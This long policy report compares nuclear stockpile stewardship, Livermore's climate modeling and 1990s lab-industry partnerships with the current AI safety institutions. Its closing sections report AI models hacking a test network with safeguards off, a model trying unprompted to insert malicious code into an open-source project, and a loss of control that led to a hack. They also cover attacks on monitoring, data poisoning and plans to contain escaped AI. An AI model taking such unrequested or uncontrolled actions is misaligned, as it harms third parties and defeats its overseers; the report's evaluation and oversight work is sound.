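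Lawrence Gates, a climate modeler at Oregon State University, asked the Energy Department to fund climate model comparisons permanently. In 1989 the department set up the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI) at Livermore, with Gates in charge. According to Potter and colleagues, the department chose Livermore partly for its computers and partly because it already had atmospheric scientists with a wide range of expertise.

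In PCMDI's first large project, every group ran its atmosphere model with the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice for 1979 to 1988. If two models produced different rainfall over India, the cause had to be in the atmosphere models. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in the 1990s, extended the method to models that include the oceans. In one of its standard experiments, carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year and doubles in about 70 years. Each group submits its output with the same variable names, units and file format, so a researcher can analyze dozens of models with one program.

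Researchers have more confidence in a result that appears in nearly every model, such as land warming faster than ocean. They learn what to study next from results that differ between models. Clouds have remained the largest source of these differences, and Potter and colleagues reported that the range had not narrowed 25 years after Cess began his work.

Agreement among climate models is weaker evidence when the models share code or assumptions. If ten models use the same sea-ice code, a mistake in it affects all ten. The National Academies committee made a similar point in 2009 about shared uncertainty across a stockpile of identical warheads. Climate science still has more independent groups than the weapons program, and anyone can examine its results. In the weapons program, only Los Alamos and Livermore can check each other's work on the nuclear parts.

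### Why other scientists came to depend on Livermore

Comparing models required someone to set the formats and to check and store the submissions, and PCMDI took on this work. In 2003 it agreed to collect and distribute the simulations for the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. It gathered 31 terabytes of data and shared them with more than 1,200 scientists, who wrote over 300 journal articles. The Department of Energy's *PCMDI Fact Sheet* credits the program with a "fundamental cultural shift", after which researchers expected open access to climate simulations.

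The archive has since grown enormously. Harvey (2026) reports in *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling* that American groups contributed about 1 petabyte (a thousand terabytes) to CMIP's last major round and gained access to about 15. Livermore became one of a few places in the world that store the whole collection. Without such hubs, a scientist would have to request data from each modeling group separately. The department's own model supplied fewer simulations than the other American centers' models, so the department's influence came mainly from the standards and the archive.

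### Ocean, ice and E3SM

Los Alamos contributed its expertise in fluid dynamics. In the early 1990s its scientists wrote the Parallel Ocean Program for the Connection Machine, one of the first computers with thousands of processors. The National Center for Atmospheric Research, a leading climate modeling center, later used the program as the ocean component of its climate model.

The laboratory's sea-ice model, CICE, solved a numerical problem. Pack ice hardly gives when winds push it together, and a code that represents this directly needs extremely short time steps. Elizabeth Hunke and John Dukowicz gave the simulated ice an artificial elasticity, which allowed longer steps and suited parallel computers. Dukowicz had worked on methods for the laboratory's other fluid codes and helped write the ocean model. Climate centers including Britain's adopted CICE, which brought Los Alamos users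 abroad but made the world's climate models a little less independent of one another.

In 2014 the Energy Department began building a complete model of its own, now called the Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM). An Earth system model usually combines models of the atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land, as a scientist at the Colorado center told Undark (2025), and can add chemistry and biology. E3SM started from that center's model, and the department's laboratories rewrote much of it for their supercomputers. Livermore leads the project, and Los Alamos supplies the ocean and ice components.

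E3SM's programmers, like their colleagues in the weapons program, have had to move old codes to machines that rely on graphics processors. According to the program of an April 2026 workshop, *High and Ultra-high Resolution Modeling of the Earth System*, the team is rewriting its ocean model in C++ for these processors. It aims for a default resolution of about 10 kilometers in the next version.

### Shared staff and machines

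The evidence that people moved from weapons work to climate research consists of individual careers such as Leith's. Links between climate programs are easier to see. David Bader directed PCMDI and later led E3SM. PCMDI's staff page of August 2025 listed 16 people at Livermore and five affiliated contributors, one of whom, Peter Caldwell, now leads E3SM. A group that small could not have absorbed many weapons designers even if they had wanted to join.

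The computers used for weapons and climate work overlap more in design than in daily use. Weapons codes run on classified computers, while the E3SM team has used a civilian center run by Berkeley Lab. Edwards lists modeling skill, the management of very large data sets, and supercomputers as what the laboratories could offer climate science after the Cold War. A climate program can therefore keep people practiced in writing large simulations and judging their errors, but it gives them no practice with plutonium or the conditions inside a warhead. It could supply recruits who already knew how to simulate but would still need years with experienced designers.

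### The budgets of 2025 and 2026

The climate work has its own budget within the Energy Department's Biological and Environmental Research program, which also pays for the Joint Genome Institute. In its 2027 budget, the White House promised to "stop wasting" that program's resources on climate change. The sources are the Department of Energy's *Biological and Environmental Research FY 2026 Congressional Justification* and *Biological and Environmental Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

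| Millions of dollars, by fiscal year | 2025 enacted | 2026 requested | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth system modeling, including E3SM | 109.3 | 30.0 | 118.5 | 29.0 |
| Atmospheric research | 28.7 | 0 | 39.5 | 0 |
| Environmental research | 82.8 | 0 | 96.0 | 0 |
| Facilities and data | 148.5 | 57.8 | 176.0 | 60.5 |
| Total | 369.2 | 87.8 | 430.0 | 89.4 |

The proposed cuts were deeper than the modeling budget alone shows, because the department planned to use that budget to pay for whatever remained of the atmospheric and environmental research. The three budget lines together received $254 million in 2026, so the $29 million requested for 2027 would have been a cut of 89 percent.

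Congress rejected the 2026 request and gave modeling more than the year before. *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee proposed $370.1 million for the whole group for 2027. That is 14 percent below 2026 but about four times the request, and the committee expressed support for the modeling work.

Congress protected the funding better than it protected climate research. In the 2026 request, the department wrote that, under its 2025 budget, any E3SM activities "involving climate are terminated". The model itself survived, and Gary Geernaert, the official responsible for the division, told the team in *From the Program Manager, November ’25* that E3SM remained a high-priority investment and called its use of AI a success story. Climate modelers had often looked a century ahead, but the department now wants forecasts for weeks to years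 ahead to help energy companies plan for water shortages and ice storms. In its 2027 request, the department also promotes an AI substitute for the full E3SM code that runs 100 times as fast as earlier versions.

Some work on slow changes continued, and Caldwell (2026), in *From the PI, February ’26*, described preparations for simulations of the Greenland ice sheet. The team plans to release its next version in January 2028. But staff cuts had reached the office that funds the project, and E3SM had three program managers between September 2025 and February 2026.

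The Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, a network of instruments that measures clouds and radiation for the modelers, was in more danger. The department asked to close it in 2026 and, after Congress kept it funded, asked again for 2027. Closing an observing station leaves a permanent gap in the record, whereas a team can resume work on a shelved computer code if enough of its authors are still around.

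Livermore's role in CMIP proved the hardest to defend. By March 2026, Harvey reports, it was unclear whether the department would submit simulations to the new round, CMIP7, or store data for it. PCMDI's website already directed questions about CMIP7 to the project's international office. Paul Durack, a scientist on PCMDI's staff list the previous August, had moved to a state agency in Western Australia, and he called American leadership "quite diminished". Most of the archive's benefits went to scientists around the world who had no say in the American budget, while E3SM had a use that the administration valued. A shared archive of AI safety tests at a government laboratory would likewise need domestic users with a reason to defend it.

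American researchers can still download data that other countries publish, so by withdrawing the United States would mainly lose its influence over the standards, quick access to the full collection and free criticism of its models. Work has continued elsewhere. *Why Germany is building an ark for US climate data* (Schwägerl, 2026) describes technicians in Hamburg preparing about 5 petabytes of new storage for backup copies of American simulations, in case the administration interferes with them. By November, researchers were already discussing results from the first CMIP7 submissions, according to *All things CMIP7* (2026), a seminar page of the European modeling project EERIE.

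## Industrial partnerships and the search for a new mission

Genomics and climate research grew out of the laboratories' early work on radiation and fallout, but officials promoted industrial partnerships as a new mission for laboratories that had less weapons work after the Cold War. Clinton (1993) told a crowd at Los Alamos that the laboratory would become "the leading edge of our prosperity", as it had been of the nation's security. Hecker (1993), the laboratory's director, wrote that using its talent for society and industry would also "keep the requisite defense expertise strong". By 2001 Congress had withdrawn all the special funding for partnerships at the weapons laboratories.

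### How the agreements worked

Since 1986, federal laboratories with government staff had been able to sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies. The weapons laboratories, which contractors run, could not do so until the National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act of 1989 allowed it. Congress listed national security first among the law's purposes, according to the text in the National Research Council's *Technology Commercialization* (1998).

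GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2002) describes the usual terms of these partnerships. A company and a laboratory choose a project that fits the laboratory's mission, and scientists from both work on it. The two institutions typically share the cost. The company may pay the laboratory, but the laboratory may not give the company money. If a project needs $1 million of work from each side, the company gets the benefit of $2 million of research for half the price.

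The partners agree in advance on the rights to inventions. Usually whoever makes an invention owns it and the other side gets a license. The statute, *Cooperative research and development agreements* in the U.S. Code, lets the government keep results confidential for up to five years, so the company has time to develop a product before competitors can read about the work. In return, the Energy Department required the company to manufacture substantially in the United States or show some other benefit to the American economy. Laboratory managers told GAO that this requirement discouraged large multinationals such as IBM.

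The department also insisted on approving each agreement at headquarters. Officials gave several reasons in GAO's *Opportunities to Improve DOE's CRADAs* (1994), including a tradition of keeping outsiders away from weapons secrets. They also hoped that central control would draw attention to the program and help justify its funding. In the mid-1990s a simple agreement between one company and one laboratory took about seven and a half months to put in place.

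### Five years up, six years down

Starting in fiscal year 1991, Congress provided special funds to pay the laboratories' share of these projects, with one fund for the weapons laboratories and plants and a smaller one for civilian laboratories. GAO counted the agreements at the 12 laboratories, including civilian ones, that did nearly all of this work.

| Fiscal year | Special funds for weapons laboratories and plants (millions of dollars) | New agreements, 12 laboratories | Active agreements, 12 laboratories |
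|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 49 | 164 | 194 |
| 1993 | 141 | 241 | 426 |
| 1994 | 206 | 393 | 762 |
| 1995 | 214 | 424 | 1,088 |
| 1996 | 100 | 250 | 1,111 |
| 1997 | 59 | 190 | 960 |
| 1998 | 56 | 196 | 838 |
| 1999 | 43 | 223 | 841 |
| 2000 | 15 | 128 | 800 |
| 2001 | 0 | 166 | 606 |

New agreements fell by about 40 percent in 1996, when Congress cut the weapons laboratories' fund by more than half. The number of active agreements still rose slightly that year because most projects ran for several years. Active agreements at the weapons laboratories eventually fell by more than 60 percent. Laboratories were supposed to replace the special funding with money from their regular research budgets, but their program managers mostly declined. Sandia ended 18 agreements early in fiscal year 2000 for lack of funds.

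Companies kept some interest in the laboratories. The number of contracts under which an outside customer paid the full cost of the research rose from 350 in 1992 to 1,527 in 2001. But GAO noted that these contracts benefited the laboratories less, because laboratory scientists rarely worked alongside the customer's and the customer usually owned the results.

Cooperative agreements held up better where working with industry was already part of the sponsor's job. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory had 14 agreements in 1996 and 21 in 2001, and its regular research program helped fund most of them.

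### Making chips with extreme ultraviolet light

The largest agreement concerned lithography, the step in chipmaking that uses light to print a circuit pattern on silicon. Shorter wavelengths can print finer features, so chipmakers can fit more on each chip. Extreme ultraviolet light has a very short wavelength, but most materials absorb it, including the glass in ordinary lenses. Machines that use it have to steer it with specially coated mirrors.

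The weapons laboratories had relevant skills in optics, precision machining and thin coatings. According to Sandia, Livermore's early work on reflective coatings made it possible to manipulate the light, and Sandia's researchers found new ways to produce it. Sandia was working with industrial partners months before the 1989 law.

In March 1997 a consortium led by Intel and including Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices signed a cooperative agreement with the Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley laboratories (Schacht and McLoughlin, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, 1998). The laboratories' teams worked as a single "virtual" laboratory under one director. The companies promised $250 million over three years to cover all of the laboratories' costs, and other American companies could join for at least $5 million (Semiconductor Digest, *Industry funds DOE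 lithography development*, 1997). The consortium was paying about $83 million a year when Congress was giving the whole weapons complex less than $60 million for partnerships.

The Dutch toolmaker ASML had joined the program by 1999 (Photonics Online, *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team*). In April 2001 the partners celebrated a milestone at Sandia's California site, where Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, recalled that the method had once been "perhaps one of the dark horses" among its rivals (Sandia Lab News, *Extreme excitement*). But the equipment was still too slow, and the partners extended the agreement to 2005 with up to $65 million more (Sandia Lab News, *EUVL CRADA extended to 2005*). Intel had said in 1997 that the group hoped to have the technology in factories early in the next decade, but chipmakers did not use it for volume production until the late 2010s, and they bought the machines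 from ASML.

This is the best case for the partnerships, because companies wanted the laboratories' work enough to pay for it in full, and an important industry came out of it. It still fell short of what the sponsors had promised. The 1989 law was meant to strengthen American industry, but a Dutch company ended up selling the machines. The work helped the laboratories by keeping specialists in optics and coatings busy, but it gave nobody practice in assessing warheads. Few other companies would pay on these terms. Several laboratory managers told GAO that companies had dropped promising projects after learning they would have to cover much of the laboratory's cost.

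### The Galvin task force

By 1994 the Energy Department was unsure how many laboratories it needed. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary asked a task force to examine the future of ten of them, including the three weapons laboratories, and to consider restructuring or closing parts of the system. Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, led the task force, and most of the other members were business executives and academics. Its report, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), came out after ten months.

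The task force thought its most important finding was that government ownership and operation of the laboratories "does not work well". On paper a contractor ran each laboratory, but in practice Congress and the department dictated how it worked. The department's orders to some major laboratories contained about 30,000 requirements. Each laboratory went through 200 to 400 oversight reviews a year, and one audit team had 150 people. When a laboratory wanted to outsource its cafeteria, it had to write a complete workforce restructuring plan for 22 workers.

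Galvin's group wanted Congress to transfer the laboratories to one or more nonprofit corporations, with the government as their customer. Its members disagreed about whether to include the weapons laboratories. The group predicted that the change would make the laboratories 20 to 50 percent more effective, but based this largely on the guesses of laboratory staff and on experience in private companies. Its examples of red tape were also anecdotes from staff, which showed that the burden was real but not how much of it was unnecessary.

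The task force also called it a myth that the laboratories could become "cornucopias of relevant technology" for industry in general. Product development depends on constant contact with customers, which government scientists lack, so companies would have to choose and direct the projects. But the companies would then be deciding how to spend public money. The task force saw no good way to avoid this problem unless a project served both the company and one of the department's own missions in national security, energy or the environment. It expected the best results from long-term research in those fields and the worst from short-term product work outside them.

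It also criticized how the laboratories chose their partners. When a company proposed an agreement, the department usually did not invite competing proposals or ask independent experts whether the work was sound. Officials measured success largely by how many agreements they signed, which did not show what the agreements achieved. Some agreements covered research that the laboratories would have done anyway.

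The chipmaking agreement, signed two years later, is a partial counterexample. Semiconductors were outside the department's traditional fields, where the task force expected little. But the companies paid for the work themselves, which largely removed the conflict over public money that had worried Galvin's group.

### Livermore's reprieve

The task force recommended that Livermore gradually give up most of its weapons work. Livermore was responsible for only four of the eleven warhead designs then in the stockpile, and the task force saw the most duplication in weapons design. Over five years Livermore would transfer its work on nuclear materials to Los Alamos and, as conditions allowed, its direct support for the stockpile to the other two weapons laboratories. It would keep enough design skill to work on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It would also review Los Alamos's judgments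 for several years, until the department found another way to check them.

The task force argued that peer review alone did not justify two design laboratories. But its report ranked attracting and keeping skilled people as the first task of stewardship, ahead of inspecting the weapons or running experiments. Outside reviewers could have criticized Los Alamos's work, but they would have struggled to stay expert without warheads of their own to maintain. The Foster panel later found that rivalry between the two laboratories was the strongest check in the annual assessment, so the task force's argument about peer review now looks weak.

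O'Leary at first leaned toward the recommendation on Livermore. She changed her mind when her department estimated the savings at just under $50 million a year, a little over 1 percent of the roughly $4 billion it was requesting for stewardship. Clinton (1995), in *Statement on the Future of Federal Laboratories*, said the "continued vitality" of all three weapons laboratories was essential to maintaining the stockpile without tests. O'Leary called this "the price we pay to forswear nuclear testing", according to Physics Today's *Clinton Directive Gives Nuclear Labs New Lease on Life as Stockpile Stewards*. Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said the decision had more to do with politics than with science or defense. His criticism had some basis, since the test ban bargain required the support of all three laboratory directors, but the case for independent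 review does not depend on it.

The government acted on some of the complaints about red tape. In 1995 the department cut its orders to the laboratories from 312 to 156, and in a one-year trial it cut business reviews at 16 laboratories from 324 to 21 (White House's *Status of Federal Laboratory Reforms*). But some new orders, with their guidance, were longer than the old ones. The department also created an advisory board on laboratory management, though it could not order changes.

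Congress never set up the nonprofit corporations. The department also did not name the single lead laboratory for each mission that the task force had wanted. One laboratory director pointed out in GAO's *Uncertain Progress in Implementing Reforms* (1998) that 12 of the department's 15 major programs still had more than one main laboratory. Another wrote of the proposal to merge energy programs that "no reorganization has occurred".

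### Why the stockpile won the money

Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995, and most of them disliked paying for companies' research. According to the Congressional Research Service (2000), they preferred to encourage innovation through taxes, patents and antitrust law. The opening statement at a House hearing raised the question of whether taxpayers should get their money back when a partnership led to a profitable product. In 1996 Congress had the department abolish the headquarters office that promoted the partnerships, which left them without a senior defender.

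Members who objected to industrial subsidies did not necessarily oppose the laboratories as a whole, and could still vote for maintaining the arsenal. In 1995, the House voted down cuts of 15 and 33 percent to the laboratories' budgets, according to the American Institute of Physics.

The weapons laboratories' partnership money came from the weapons program, so once Congress withdrew that money, each agreement had to compete with stewardship for funds. Research managers judged proposals by whether they helped the stockpile, and many did not help enough. The President needed a yearly assessment of the weapons, and a failure of stewardship would have meant a return to nuclear testing, whereas canceling a partnership disappointed one company, which could often find the technology elsewhere.

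The laboratories had argued for the new mission by citing their talented staff and rare equipment. The task force found it ironic that they were searching so hard for new missions while urgent work in their old ones remained unfinished, and it said they could not expect to keep their size this way. Their talent turned out to be a good reason to give them a task that already mattered, but a weak reason to create a mission when there was no such task. An AI safety institute would probably have the same difficulty if it could not name a decision that depended on its advice.

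The loss hurt the laboratories. NNSA officials said in GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2001) that the agreements had helped the laboratories recruit and keep experienced staff. Hecker had therefore been partly right about the agreements' value to the weapons program, but nobody seems to have measured the effect well enough to use it to defend the budget.

### Research the directors choose

The laboratories also continued to try new things through laboratory-directed research and development, in which a director sets aside a small percentage of the laboratory's funding for projects that its own scientists propose. Galvin's group supported this freedom because the group thought small projects at the edge of current work keep a laboratory lively. But once a project with little connection to the department's missions outgrew the director's account, the group wanted the laboratory to find another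 sponsor or move the work to the private sector.

In 2016 Congress set each weapons laboratory's share at 5 to 7 percent of its national security funding from the department. A laboratory with $2 billion of such funding would have $100 million to $140 million a year. That is about half to two-thirds of what partnerships at all the weapons laboratories and plants received in 1995, without adjusting for inflation.

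Directors' funds have lasted partly because they are a levy on many programs, which makes them harder to eliminate than a single budget line. Scientists also propose the projects and can stay close to what they do well. The main objection is that sponsors pay for research they did not request. The levy also rises and falls with the weapons budget, so it can help a busy laboratory explore new fields but cannot sustain one that has lost its main task.

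## Where AI safety expertise sits today

Unlike the weapons laboratories of the 1990s, which were established institutions that needed more work, AI safety now has urgent work and few established institutions. Most of the people who can test frontier AI models, explain their behavior and correct it work for the companies that build the models. The rest work for government institutes, private testing firms, nonprofits, universities and the weapons laboratories.

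### What the models can already do

Some AI models already have dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether AI models could break into a well-designed system on their own. Its builders designed the network to withstand likely threats, put the design through a security review and left no deliberate way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, reports tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

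*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs and needed about five hours. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a 78 percent success rate would succeed in all 12 only about 5 percent of the time. The conditions favored the models, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Still, no model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now.

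Companies can keep such abilities behind safeguards only for a while. In mid-2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, so if the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between about January and April 2027.

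It is therefore too late to preserve AI safety expertise to prepare for the first dangerous model. It is still unclear whether people can keep control of much more capable systems, and AISI has already seen models exceed their instructions. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 cases of out-of-scope behavior. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their misuse filters. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried, without being asked, to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

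In September, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra took harmful actions that nobody requested more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model is much harder for users to trick into giving forbidden help. A company can thus get better at preventing misuse while its models become more likely to cause harm without being asked.

### The companies and their outside testers

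Only the companies can do all of the safety work, because they hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and only they can retrain it when a test goes badly. OpenAI monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does, including its written reasoning. It also runs an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its makers intend, and can block internal use of the model based on the result. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own account of how well this works. AISI provides a partial check, since one of its teams attacks frontier companies' monitoring systems to find weaknesses.

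Private firms do some of the outside testing. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model completed all the individual tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting software flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94 and 85 percent respectively. The model hardly improved at avoiding detection, with 52 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. Irregular concluded that it could threaten real systems but had not successfully attacked fully hardened targets.

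Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had beaten Zero Energy every time. The findings are compatible because the targets were different, but someone who had read only Irregular's assessment would probably have underestimated the model. Part of the difference may come from how much computing each tester allowed. AISI has shown that raising the usual cap on an agent's computing changes how capable the agent appears. Choosing the cap takes judgment, as does deciding how to combine the errors in a warhead's margin.

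Nonprofit and university researchers contribute more to methods and explanation than to testing unreleased models. AISI paid Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, to interview AI researchers about when AI might automate their work. It also worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, on a study suggesting that attackers could corrupt a model's training data more easily than experts had thought. In February 2026 AISI's Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants and a £27 million fund, which averages £450,000 per grant if the fund pays for nothing else. Universities lack the computers to train anything like a frontier model, so their researchers depend on what companies choose to share.

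### The two government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford (AISI). The UK government calls its testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). It also gives away much of its testing software, including a general-purpose framework called Inspect, which new teams elsewhere could build on.

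The US counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is a research unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

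CAISI has had good access to models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. The center's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI.

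Estimates of CAISI's and AISI's budgets differ mainly in what they count. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan, bringing CAISI's total to $15 million, and puts AISI's funding at almost six times that, or just under $90 million. Either estimate of AISI's budget is tiny next to the $4 billion to $5 billion a year that the founders of stockpile stewardship requested.

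| | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Science department | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Annual funding | About $80 million to $90 million | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Legal basis | Research organization with no direct regulatory powers | Unit whose duties are not set in law |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
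| Publication | Regular, including its own failures | Stopped publishing model assessments in June 2026 |

The institutes also differ in influence. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but that a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders decided the outcome. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. For the annual stockpile assessment, the President needed weapons scientists to answer a question every year, and CAISI has no equivalent role.

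### AI work at the weapons laboratories

The weapons laboratories contribute to AI safety mainly through their knowledge of weapons. In November 2024 the US institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The members share expertise and equipment, develop tests and jointly assess risks in fields such as cybersecurity and nuclear, chemical and biological security. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

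Companies need this arrangement for nuclear questions because the facts that would make an AI model's answer dangerous are classified, so they cannot write a full test alone. Anthropic has worked with NNSA on such tests since 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96 percent accuracy in early trials.

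The laboratories also use the companies' models. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that researchers from Livermore and Sandia could also use. That July, Livermore gave its staff of about 10,000 access to Anthropic's Claude. The Genesis Mission will bring in more AI, but its purpose is to speed up research, not to make models safer. Staff who use a model every day learn where it goes wrong, which is useful, but few learn how to find out why or how to fix it.

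Three Los Alamos authors proposed a larger role in November 2025. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argued that the country's defense plans assume a pace of scientific progress that AI is about to overturn. Their example was a search for new ways to break codes. Six experts at $20,000 a month each might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of $1.44 million. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300, each idea would cost 30 cents, so the agents would be the better buy even if each of their ideas were four million times less likely to work. The comparison applies only to problems whose answers are cheap to check.

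The paper therefore proposed an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility where agents would search for threats before adversaries found them. It also proposed a separate organization within the laboratories, protected from old procedures, to try out new ways of working.

A shorter part of the paper deals with AI that has escaped human control. It argues that deterrence might fail against such a system because it could not be threatened as a government can. The paper calls for close monitoring, including a machine cut off from outside networks, where scientists could study rogue AI in realistic conditions. It also calls for better secrecy, since developers currently train models on public discussions of how to catch them, and recommends preparing teams and resources for an escape.

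Generous and colleagues were funded by their laboratory's own AI office, which would gain from a larger program. Most of their plan concerns what rivals might do with AI, and the factory would mainly develop and evaluate military technology. The isolated machine is the part closest to AI safety. The laboratories are well suited to run it because they already operate large computers on closed networks, but they would still need to recruit people who understand how the models work.

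### Pay, departures and voluntary access

Government institutes cannot match what the companies pay. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 at the European Union's AI regulator, while technical staff at the top companies can easily earn more than $1 million. EU staff pay little tax, which offsets some of the difference. AISI contributes 28.97 percent of salary to its employees' pensions (AISI), but this narrows the gap only slightly.

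Some people accept lower pay, as Christiano did. The weapons workers surveyed in 1999 also rated interesting work above salary, although none of them could have earned eight times as much elsewhere for the same skills. But the institutes hire from a small pool of people, and sometimes from one another. One of the EU office's early safety hires came from AISI and another from Google.

Politics has disrupted CAISI more visibly than pay has. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information,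 that the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, ABC News wrote that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this could lead the administration to soften the center's findings, while others thought it might bring more influence and money.

The center was not replacing the people it lost. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, lists six teams, none of which was hiring. The center also employs only US citizens, as the weapons laboratories do for classified work, which further limits whom it can hire.

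In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials about the reported order (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). Since then, some of the center's work has reached the public through partners. AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and the company Scale AI released a test of chemistry risks that came out of its partnership with the center (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). A ban on publishing deprives researchers of the outside criticism that exposes their mistakes, and makes it harder for them to build a reputation that could make up for lower pay.

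Finally, every government tester needs the companies' consent. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing or approval. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention the Energy Department or its weapons laboratories.

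The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outsider to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because their contracts restrict outside work and they have no stake in the result. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are also federally funded research centers, but the paper does not suggest them.

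### Bills to make the center permanent

A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but it would not force companies to hand over models unless Congress added that power. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved Republican Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization only sets a limit, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill also caps the number of technical experts the center could hire. Obernolte tried to remove the cap and raise the funding to $100 million, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

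The following month OpenAI disclosed a loss of control that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Obernolte said the incident underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission" (FedScoop). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organizations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Transformer wrote in July that the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress because most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws.

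The smaller bill would also commission a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some members of the House committee have discussed moving it to another department, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing products for danger. The Energy Department is one candidate, since it has national security staff and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Moving there would put CAISI in the same department as the weapons laboratories and give it colleagues who have worked for decades under a legal duty to report bad news. It would also expose CAISI to the competition for money that ended the laboratories' industrial partnerships.

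## Whether the stewardship model fits AI safety

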